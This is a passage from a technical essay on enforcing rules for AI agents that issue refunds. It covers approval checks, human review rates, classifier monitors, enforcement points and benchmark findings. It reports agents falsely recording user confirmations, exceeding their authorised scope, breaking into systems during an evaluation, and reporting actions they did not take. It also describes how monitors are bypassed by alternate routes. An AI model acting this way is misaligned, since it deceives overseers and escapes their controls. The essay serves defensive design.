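The third design stops every unapproved action but still sends 1,514 messages twice, because a resumed workflow passes through the gate again with the same valid approval. The fourth stores an idempotency key for each action and blocks repeats. These counts come from rates the author made up, not from measurements of a real system, and the last total is close to what multiplying the rates gives (10,000 × 0.91 × 0.79 = 7,189). The table demonstrates that approval and deduplication are separate jobs, but a shop can't use it to predict how many duplicates to expect.

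### What counts as an approval

The monitor needs a predicate for "a person has approved this refund". A reasonable version looks like this, where `r` is the stored approval record for the pending call:

```
r.decision == "approve"
  and r.approver in refund_managers
  and r.tool == call.tool
  and r.arguments == call.arguments
  and now < r.expires
  and not r.used
```

The approver must have the authority to decide. The customer would approve her own $150 refund, so the system has to record her consent separately from the manager's permission. The record of the manager's approval must also arrive through a channel the model can't write to, such as a page where the manager has logged in. If it arrives as text in the conversation, the agent or an attacker can forge it.

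Comparing the arguments prevents an approval for $150 from covering a later call for $1,500. LangChain similarly advises companies with a separate approval system to create a new job for a changed request and not to let the answer to the old request rewrite it.

The expiry date limits how much circumstances can change between the decision and the call. The frameworks wait indefinitely, so the application has to enforce the expiry date. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends treating a review that times out as a refusal.

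Finally, `used` stops one approval from being used for two refunds. The monitor has to check and set `used` in a single database operation, or two copies of the run could both find the approval unused. If the payment times out, a retry with the same idempotency key is still the same refund and shouldn't need a second approval.

The Agent-C study shows how easily a design can fail the first requirement. Some τ-bench policies require the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it acts. To express this in Agent-C's rules, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace and doesn't change the shop's data. Agent-C can then require a call to `action_confirmed` before a cancellation, for example.

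The model itself calls `action_confirmed`. In Agent-C's formal definition, the only events added to the trace during a session are the model's tool calls and Agent-C's own error reports. Agent-C can therefore guarantee that the model reported a confirmation, but not that the user gave one. An agent that misread "maybe" as "yes", or that had learned which call unlocks the cancellation, would satisfy the rule, and any conformance score for these rules would count its false report as compliance. The study doesn't measure how often this happened, and it may be rare with honest models, but the rule still depends on the model it is supposed to constrain. The framework could fix this without changing the rule by recording the confirmation itself when the user presses a button.

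Existing approval features also relax the other conditions for convenience. In the OpenAI SDK, a reviewer can choose `alwaysApprove`, which approves the same tool for the rest of the run, even after the run is saved and resumed. If the manager uses it for the $150 refund, a later $5,000 refund in that run goes out without another approval. When an agent operates a computer, one approval can also cover a batch of actions, such as moving the mouse and then clicking. Claude's "approve and remember" saves an answer as a rule that applies to matching calls. These options make sense for reading files, but a refund tool shouldn't offer them.

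Delegation between agents also causes false approvals. Anthropic explains that when one agent gives a task to a second, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Claude Code checks the task at delegation, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's request.

### How well do people review?

An approval can meet all these conditions and still come from someone who didn't read the request. Users accept 93% of permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's post of August 2026. Neither figure proves carelessness, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user would accept 97% of them too. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work. That suggests people do read some requests,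 although a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because it is dangerous.

Measuring what reviewers miss requires showing them actions they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

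Anthropic ran its automatic mode on the same commands, and the mode blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had stopped. The testers worked in an artificial environment where errors had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result and doesn't report comparable figures for harmless commands that the testers or the mode refused. Even so, these concerns can't easily explain a difference of 75 percentage points.

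People did much better in a smaller, preregistered experiment on overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the task needs (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). One group answered permission prompts while the agent worked, a second used an automatic mode, and a third wrote permission policies in advance. The group that answered prompts approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, about 40%, and refused the rest.

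Differences in what people saw in the two studies probably explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 60%. In the second study, 34 people made 238 decisions, an average of seven overreaching actions each, so they regularly had something to refuse. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Real work is usually closer to Anthropic's test, since most of what a competent agent proposes is fine.

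The experiment is also evidence against just asking users to write their rules in advance. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, but the main analysis included more policy writers and found a similar difference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched the prompts off, typically to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports fall into both groups. This sample can't be used to estimate how often prompts prevented damage, because it includes only cases where damage occurred.

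Reviewing an action is also harder than clicking yes or no. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to judge each step as an expert would, follow a plan with many steps, and remember what the agent has already done, with little help from the screen. A better approval prompt could provide some of that help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the entire approach. For the refund agent, "Pay $150 to a card that was not used for this order; cannot be reversed" would be much more helpful than the bare tool call.

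### Replacing the person with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a language model decides whether to approve an action, as a person would at an approval gate, so the mode isn't a runtime contract in the narrow sense.

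The published design has two stages. First, a classifier model gives a quick yes or no to each action that the fixed rules haven't already settled. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reconsiders the action with careful reasoning. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

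Anthropic measured both kinds of error with a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Quick stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

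Anthropic later tightened the classifier with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, and the share of deliberately constructed attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In ordinary use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

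When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person. The retry limit therefore triggers an approval gate, so people see the cases where the agent keeps making calls that get blocked.

### Few gates or many

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards, one that sends five actions a day to a reviewer and another that sends five hundred. The second can be less safe because its routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch the one dangerous request. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this argument. Researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

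However, showing fewer prompts isn't enough, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining prompts also have to show the reviewer the risks of approving.

The case for wide approval gates is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. Anthropic, for example, expects its own list of overly broad allow rules to stay incomplete. A wide gate gives a person the chance to notice a dangerous action that the author of a narrow gate didn't think of. This argument is strongest for a new agent whose mistakes the team doesn't know yet, and for work where each call matters enough to deserve real attention. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

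The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting suits coding, where a developer can watch a task go wrong over several minutes. A refund goes through in a second, too fast to interrupt, so a person has to check it first.

For most agents, the evidence favours a small number of approval gates on actions that are hard to reverse, with firm rules handling the rest. The monitor can refuse any refund that the policy forbids, and a $60 refund to the original card can go through without a manager after a successful policy check. Managers then need to review only large refunds and refunds to new recipients. The shop can use the vendor's method to measure whether they really review these. It would occasionally insert a request that breaks the policy, with no connection to the payment service,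 and count how many managers reject it.

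## Where can a rule be enforced, from the model to the tool?

An approval gate holds a refund just before the tool runs, but a developer can also enforce a rule earlier or later. There are six possible enforcement points between the model and the payment to the customer.

| Enforcement point | Information available there | What it can stop | Who controls it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
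| Training | everything in the model's context | nothing for certain, but bad calls become rarer | the model's developer | unusual or hostile text changes the model's behaviour |
| Prompt | everything in the model's context | nothing for certain | the agent's developer | the model overlooks the rule or follows other text |
| Token generation | the unfinished call, the trace, some tool data | a forbidden call before the model's turn ends | whoever runs the model | the provider hides the token probabilities |
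| Framework hook | the complete call and the trace | any call the framework passes on | the agent's developer | other code acts without a tool call, or an error counts as approval |
| Gateway | the requests sent through it | those requests | often a security team | the agent reaches the tool by another route |
| Tool's server | the request and the current data | the effect itself | the tool's owner | the rule depends on a conversation the server never receives |

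### Training and the prompt

Training adjusts the model itself so that it tends to avoid certain actions, which can help in situations that nobody described in advance. In an October 2026 study, Weng and colleagues tried to exploit 58 weaknesses in agent systems through a real model, deepseek-v4-flash. They never succeeded with 22, in 15 cases because the model, or a safety mechanism of the service hosting it, declined to produce the harmful value. The agent OpenManus runs whatever Python the model writes, but the model spotted the injected instruction in all ten attempts.

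The other 36 weaknesses did trigger. Weng and colleagues also advise against relying on the model as the defence, because replacing it changes the agent's behaviour even when the code stays the same. A shop that rents a model also has little influence on its training, and the model's developer doesn't know about the shop's $100 threshold.

The shop can put that threshold in the prompt. This takes almost no work, and a prompt can also include rules that code can't test, such as being tactful with an angry customer. But Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that prompt instructions shape what Claude tries to do and don't change what the software allows. In the PayPal case, Kamath and colleagues included the rule on payment methods in the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, still attempted the forbidden refund when it ran without Agent-C.

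Weng and colleagues found 5,017 constraints in the 40 systems they examined, and the program enforces 78% of them. Of the constraints in the prompt, 67% are only requests to the model. Code could check 268 of these requests, about a quarter, because they concern only the form of the reply. For example, TradingAgents, a finance agent, asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Comparing the names with a list would take a few lines of code.

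These figures cover every place where a program calls a model, including calls that summarise a text or grade an answer. Only 140 of the 917 model outputs in the study choose the next tool or action, so the 78% is not the share of tool-call rules that software enforces. More worrying for agents, the share of constraints that exist only in the prompt is barely lower where the stakes are high. It is 20.5% where a model's output can steer the program or run as code, and 22.1% elsewhere.

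### Checking a call while the model writes it

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. That software can exclude tokens that would break a grammar, which forces the model to write a well-formed tool call. Agent-C combines this technique with its rule check:

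1. The model generates a tool name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C tests whether the session may end there.
2. The model generates one argument at a time, and Agent-C checks the type of each value. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument, and the model writes it again.
3. When the call has all its arguments, Agent-C reads any tool data that the rules mention, such as the original payment method.
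4. Agent-C adds the candidate call to the trace and has its solver test whether the rules still leave some way to continue.
5. If they do, the framework runs the call.
6. If they don't, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool name, and the model generates a new call.

If the model writes `issue_refund(order=812, amount="sixty")`, Agent-C deletes the amount and keeps the rest. If the model writes a correct amount but hasn't checked the policy yet, the call passes the grammar and type checks, but the solver rejects it. The model then has to start again from the tool name and might call `check_policy` instead. Both loops have a limit on attempts.

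Starting again after a rejected call helps only if the model then writes something different. In the experiments, the Qwen3 models always took the most probable token, so an unchanged second attempt would produce the same call. Kamath and colleagues therefore describe resampling with a penalty on the rejected call. Deleting part of a reply takes little extra computation, because the model's computations for the prompt remain in memory and it has to redo only the deleted part.

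Agent-C can't exclude tokens with closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, because that requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers don't reveal. Instead, it waits for the complete reply and checks the call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the reply and sends the entire prompt again. A provider can apply a grammar on its own servers. In *Harness Engineering*, the blogger rickhigh describes a strict mode that makes Claude's arguments match the tool's schema, but an argument schema doesn't enforce the shop's rules.

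Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy, and the token counts are averages per agent invocation.

| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, re-prompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 42.11% | 36.52% | 39.27% | 36.73% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
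| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Both methods enforced the rules equally well, but they differed in how many tokens they output and how many tasks they completed. In retail, subtracting the rejected tokens from the output leaves about 342 tokens with either method, so almost all of the extra output comes from discarded calls. The difference in completed tasks is less certain, because it amounts to about six of the 115 retail tasks and was measured with one small model.

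The re-prompting procedure may cause part of the waste. The published version sends the same input on every attempt, so a model that always takes the most probable token will tend to repeat its rejected call. Adding the reason for the refusal to the next prompt would probably help, though Kamath and colleagues don't test that.

### The framework's hook

Most frameworks can run a developer's function after the model has finished its reply and before the tool starts. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain, CrewAI and others. In each case, the tool waits for the hook's decision. Because the framework triggers the hook, an attacker who gets the model to request a refund can't use the model to skip the check.

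A framework hook is a natural place for ordering rules and retry limits. The hook receives the complete call, the framework has the trace, and a refusal goes straight back to the model with a reason. The rule can also be an ordinary function that several frameworks share. rickhigh uses one booking check in both the Claude Agent SDK and LangChain, changing only the few lines that connect it to each.

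Developers have to install the check, however. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits the default paths of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and finds that they leave it to the developer to decide whether a call is authorised. In its demonstration, a real framework sends an unauthorised payout to a simulated payment system when no guard is installed, and refuses the identical call when one is. Another test sets the amount to NaN ("not a number"). A plain check for amounts greater than 100 would let this pass without approval, because NaN is never greater than 100.

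A hook can also fail by allowing a tool call when its check breaks. Weng and colleagues describe an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call follows a security policy. If the request fails, or the model's reply is empty or can't be parsed, the enforcer returns "allow". Five of its six return paths return "allow". Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but the enforcer has already converted the error into an ordinary approval. A hook should refuse the call whenever its check doesn't produce a decision.

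The policy engine in Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, denied a harmful click in every test run. The denials had no effect because the code that performs clicks never read the engine's decision.

Finally, the agent may be able to alter the monitor. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorisation system with machine-checked proofs for its core, but the boundary between agent and monitor is made of Python objects in a single process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent allowed to run its own Python in that process could change the policy or the path calls take to their tools. Any code an agent runs therefore needs a separate process from the monitor.

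### The gateway

A gateway is a separate program that receives tool requests over the network, checks them, and forwards the permitted ones. Its main advantage is that people other than the agent's developers can control the rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules on its gateway without modifying the agent's code. The developers of the refund agent then can't relax the refund rules to make a demonstration work. Once a team attaches a policy engine, AWS blocks every call that no policy permits.

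*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines) in which the gateway also limits how often each agent may call each tool. The gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, and rejects or quarantines the server if the description later changes. This stops a server from passing review with a harmless description and then replacing it with one that contains hidden instructions.

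Ordering rules are harder to enforce at the gateway. It receives requests and whatever session details the framework attaches, but not the conversation. If `check_policy` runs inside the agent's own process and only `issue_refund` goes over the network, the gateway never receives the `check_policy` call and can't verify that it came first. The shop would have to route both tools through the gateway and keep a trace there.

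### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is the security principle that every access must be checked, whatever route it takes. An agent can bypass a rule attached to `issue_refund` if it also has a `send_payment` tool, or a shell from which it can contact the payment service. The rule has to cover the effect, here money leaving the shop, so someone has to find every tool that can cause it.

A rule can fail if it leaves open another way to perform the same action. For example, a script can get around Claude Code's block on writing to a folder. A University of Vermont guide explains that a control on Claude Code's file tools doesn't automatically cover the shell. Cursor's `beforeShellExecution` hook covers shell commands but leaves other kinds of call to other hooks.

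Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tried to list the routes systematically. They identified 15 paths by which an agent can act and worked out which of them a check would cover in each of several positions:

| Position of the check | Paths it covers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries local tool servers | 3 |
| Inside the agent framework | 5 |
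| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

The table leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a developer connects the parts. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers nearly everything because the kernel handles every file access, new process and network connection. Five paths escape checks at all the other positions. For example, an agent can hand a job to the system's scheduler, or start a background process that keeps working after its tool call has returned. Adding a gateway to a framework hook gives the developer more detail about calls that the hook already checks, but it doesn't cover these five paths.

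The count of five paths is debatable. One of them is file operations by a tool's own code, and the paper's example is Claude Code's file tools. Claude Code checks calls to those tools against its permission rules, but it doesn't check anything the tool's code does beyond the approved call.

Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths. They replayed 15 fixed actions through two agent frameworks, without a language model, and compared each control's log with a kernel record. A framework check and a gateway together covered both kinds of tool call, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, fell far short of the 13 paths a kernel control could cover in theory. It checked seven of the other eight actions but none of the seven tool calls, because none of its installed hooks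 covered them.

Even a perfect kernel check can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $600 one, because it works with file paths and network addresses, not the content of a request. The shop does better to remove the agent's other ways of making payments. If the agent has no shell, the network blocks all its connections except those to the gateway, and only the refund tool's server has the payment password, then `issue_refund` is the agent's only way to pay anyone.

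### When a check goes stale

Suppose the hook confirms that order 812 is still eligible for a refund. A second later, before the agent's refund runs, a colleague refunds the order from another screen. The check was correct when the hook made it, but the customer still gets two refunds. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Agent-C's checks of tool data have the same weakness.

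Little work on agents has addressed this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, counts two papers on it. One concerns browser agents, which may plan a click on a page that changes before they act. The other, *Mind the Gap* (2025), proposes combining the checking tool and the acting tool so that the model doesn't spend several seconds reasoning between the check and the action.

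Joining the tools shortens the gap, and the database behind them can close it. The refund tool's server can put the conditions into the same command that records the refund:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 60
WHERE id = 812
  AND policy_allows_refund
  AND refunded + 60 <= refund_limit
```

If a colleague has just refunded the order, the last condition fails, so the database changes nothing and the server doesn't pay. An outside check can't guarantee this, because someone else could change the order after the check but before the request arrives.

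Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the difference on a PostgreSQL database, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. In the first test, another program changed the data between the check and the write. In the second test, several programs changed data at random moments.

| Where the server tests the conditions | Unsafe writes, change forced into the gap | Unsafe writes, random timing |
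|---|---|---|
| in application code, before the write | 45.5% | at most 0.2% |
| permission in a separate service, the rest in the write | 9.1% | at most 0.5% |
| all in the write or the same transaction | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% in the middle column is five of the test's eleven scripted scenarios, so it reflects how many of them were dangerous. Writing with no check at all gave the same rate, so the early check caught none of these changes. The last column suggests that such accidents are rare when the write follows the check within about a millisecond. The gap is longer when a network request follows a framework hook, and it lasts many hours when an approval waits overnight.

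A server could instead compare version numbers and refuse the write whenever the record has changed since the agent read it. This also prevented every unsafe write in the scripted test, but it blocked 80% of the harmless cases, such as a change to an audit field. Testing the actual conditions blocked none of them. If a server uses version numbers, the framework should supply them rather than the model. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. The rate was 14.7% with Phi-4-mini, a small model that often wrote the wrong number.

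Refusals from the server need a good explanation too. When told only that the version had changed, four small open models retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases after a dangerous change. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

The server's check can miss dangers that the declared conditions don't mention. Zheng and colleagues prepared five such cases, including one where a file was deleted just after another record had started to refer to it, and all five got past the check. A database transaction also can't include an outside payment service, so the shop's server can record the refund as pending in the transaction and then send the payment with an idempotency key.

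The server doesn't have the trace either, but it can still enforce "check the policy before refunding" if `check_policy` stores its answer in the order record. The ordering rule then becomes a condition on data (`policy_allows_refund` in the command above) and applies to every agent and employee who uses the server.

### Combining rules with a model's judgement

Code outside the model returns the same verdict on the same trace and data every time, and a developer can test it before the agent goes live. But as *Agenra* acknowledges, a monitor can't enforce a requirement that no one has written into its policy. A model can flag a strange request that nobody anticipated, though it may not do so every time.

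Weng and colleagues took 38 weaknesses they had triggered and wrote, for each one, the smallest code change that enforced the missing constraint. Every change stopped the original attack, and 23 closed the weakness completely. Some of the remaining 15 stayed partly open because closing them required judging meaning, which pattern matching could not do.

*AgentBouncer* (2026), designed for agents that write software, intercepts the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system. A fixed profile decides the cases it covers, and a language model decides the rest by judging whether the task needs the access and whether it is safe. AgentBouncer stores the model's decisions for the rest of the run, which keeps them consistent and saves model calls but also keeps mistakes in effect. The model can extend permission for one file to everything in its parent folder, so a single mistake may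 give the agent access to much more than it asked for.

The order in which the layers apply matters as much as their number. *Agentao* (2026) describes a framework that can allow a call, prompt for approval or deny it. The framework denies some operations before applying the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override the denial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code similarly applies its deny and ask rules even when a hook allows a call. Such a system can safely include a model's judgement if the model can refuse a call but can't cancel an existing refusal.

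For the refund agent, the prompt should state all three rules, because a model given them will propose fewer calls that the software must refuse. The framework's hook checks the order of calls and counts attempts, because it has the trace and can return the reason for a refusal. The gateway controls which agents can reach the payment tool. The server checks the amount and the approval record in the same transaction that records the refund.

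Some of these checks overlap, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends designing them that way. Its gateway can block a call earlier and with more context, while the agent can't bypass the check at the server. However, someone has to keep the duplicate rules consistent. If the shop raises its approval threshold to $200 in the hook but leaves it at $100 on the server, the agent will tell a customer that her $150 refund needs no approval, and the server will then refuse to pay it.

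## How well do models keep such rules on their own?

The refund agent now has checks in the framework's hook, at the gateway and on the payment server, and someone has to write and maintain them all. Most of that work would be unnecessary if the model reliably checked the policy first, stopped after two attempts and waited for the manager. Recent models seem to follow such instructions much better than the models in most published experiments, but how much better depends a lot on the rule tested and what counts as breaking it.

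### The case for relying on training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to keep rules. They show it example conversations, then let it attempt tasks and reward the behaviour they want. To teach it whose instructions take priority, they can write conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction. The shop's prompt usually outranks the customer's messages, and text inside a tool result should have no authority. If a customer writes "skip the policy check, I'm in a hurry", a well-trained agent still checks the policy.

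Training a model to stay within scope needs different exercises. The developer can give the model a task it can't finish by permitted means, and reward it for stopping and reporting the obstacle instead of working around it. For destructive actions, the developer can reward the model for asking first or choosing a reversible step.

When this training works, it covers cases that a monitor misses. A model that has learned the purpose of the refund rule will apply it to `send_payment` as well. It can also tell whether a customer's "I suppose so" means yes, which a test on tool calls can't do.

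### OpenAI's tests of scope and restrictions

The clearest recent figures come from a test OpenAI built after its own agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time.

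That is a large improvement, though the developer measured it on its own model, with a test modelled on a failure it already knew about. OpenAI mentions the missing safeguards only for Sol, so the two models may not have run under the same conditions. Zero failures in a test also doesn't mean the model never fails. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass every case in a 300-case test about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent handling a thousand such tasks a day would exceed its scope about ten times a day.

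OpenAI also tested the models in realistic browsing and office environments. It describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions there, such as making unauthorised transactions, causing data loss or getting around controls. The refund rules are meant to prevent similar actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, has a chapter on obeying restrictions. It covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it avoids a honeypot (bait set for a misbehaving model) while struggling with a hard security problem. OpenAI ran the same tests on a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI found Terra more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope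 and to be honest about what had blocked it.

Help Net Security also reports results from a different test, which uses prompts designed to induce errors. Terra's error rate was 16.7% at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. The test doesn't measure rule-keeping, but results obtained at maximum effort may not apply to an agent run at low effort to save money.

Scope tests give a model a reason to cheat when it can't succeed honestly. A refund agent that forgets to check the policy usually has no such reason, because the refund would have gone through either way. To find mistakes like that, researchers have to compare the agent's actions in recorded runs with the written policy.

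### Correct results with broken rules

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) checked 424 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for rule violations. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract explicit rules from the agent's prompt and tool descriptions, then to judge whether each run followed them. For the airline agent in their worked example, it extracted 68 rules on what the agent may write and 36 on the order and combination of its steps.

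In that example, a customer named Sophia has seven flight reservations and asks the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, and τ²-bench gives it a perfect score. But four times it writes to Sophia and calls a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. It also tells her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", although the policy forbids subjective comments.

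AgentPex also penalises the agent for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That requirement came from a plan that a language model generated for the task, and no rule in the policy seems to demand it. Checking again is sensible because a tool can fail silently, but it is debatable whether skipping the check is a violation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect τ²-bench score in 58 of its 140 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58 (83%). Most of that figure probably comes from one rule, which forbids text and a tool call in the same message. Sharma and colleagues count 449 violations of this rule, out of 723 in total, "across 128/140 Claude traces". That leaves only 12 runs without this violation, so at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes must have broken the rule.

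Some rarer violations are much more serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was, and neither of the other two models did this. Comparing average AgentPex scores would not reveal this difference, because o4-mini scored 62.9 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 62.6.

There are also technical reasons to distrust the averages. Sharma and colleagues point out that AgentPex can extract the same instruction twice, as a rule about wording and as a rule about order, and then penalise a single mistake under both. They also judged each run only once. A manual check of 13 reported violations found no false alarms, but the sample is small.

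### How one rule can change the score from 0% to 59%

ContrAgent, which replays finished runs without a language model, produced a starker result on the same benchmark. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules from the τ²-bench policies, keeping only those that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Their joint score is the share of tasks on which the agent reached the correct final state and broke no rules in all four attempts.

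| Model and scoring | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, final state only | 59.6% | 36.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7, joint score | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7, joint score without the rule on text with tool calls | 59% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1, final state only | 52.6% | 40.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1, joint score | 46.5% | 28.0% | 12.3% |
| o4-mini, final state only | 45.6% | 38.0% | 26.3% |
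| o4-mini, joint score | 41.2% | 30.0% | 12.3% |

In 97–99% of the runs that τ²-bench counts as successful, Claude 3.7 wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn. All three policies forbid this, so once these violations count as failures, the model passed no task on all four attempts. Without that rule, its retail score is almost the same as the original, which means that it also followed the other rules on nearly every retail task it completed reliably. About ten points of the loss remain in the airline domain and about six in telecom, because the model broke other rules in those policies.

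The joint score gives saying "Let me look that up" while looking something up the same weight as issuing a refund without a policy check. For most shops the first violation is harmless, and a framework could easily hold back the text. A shop that saw only the 0% would wrongly conclude that Claude 3.7 was useless for work with rules. To be useful, conformance figures have to be reported for each rule separately, so that the shop can decide which violations it cares about.

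Requiring four clean attempts also makes small failure rates look larger. If an agent breaks some rule in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, it completes four runs without a violation only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The test is fair for a business that needs consistency, but it doesn't measure the share of individual runs with a violation.

The scores can also miss serious violations, because the 37 rules leave out everything that depends on the benchmark's database. An agent could pay a refund to an account the policy doesn't allow and still be scored as having broken no rules.

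Some of the violations are the kind that an ordering rule covers. In the telecom domain, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage, and it broke this group of rules in 46% of its successful runs. It kept every rule in all four attempts on 92.1% of the retail tasks but only 14.9% of the telecom tasks, so a model's record on one policy seems to be a poor guide to its record on another.

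### Broken rules and false statements

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right final state but breaks the procedure on the way. They tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on τ-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge. Of the runs that reached the right final state, between 27% and 78% were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

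Only part of this concerns tool calls. A success also counts as corrupt if the agent misstates the policy, reports wrong data, claims an action it didn't take, misreads the customer's wishes or leaves a question unanswered. The last column below is closer to what a runtime contract covers. It gives the share of all runs, successful or not, in which the agent's actions complied with the policy.

| Model and domain | Success | Success without a violation | Actions complied with policy |
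|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 91% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 50% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 36% |

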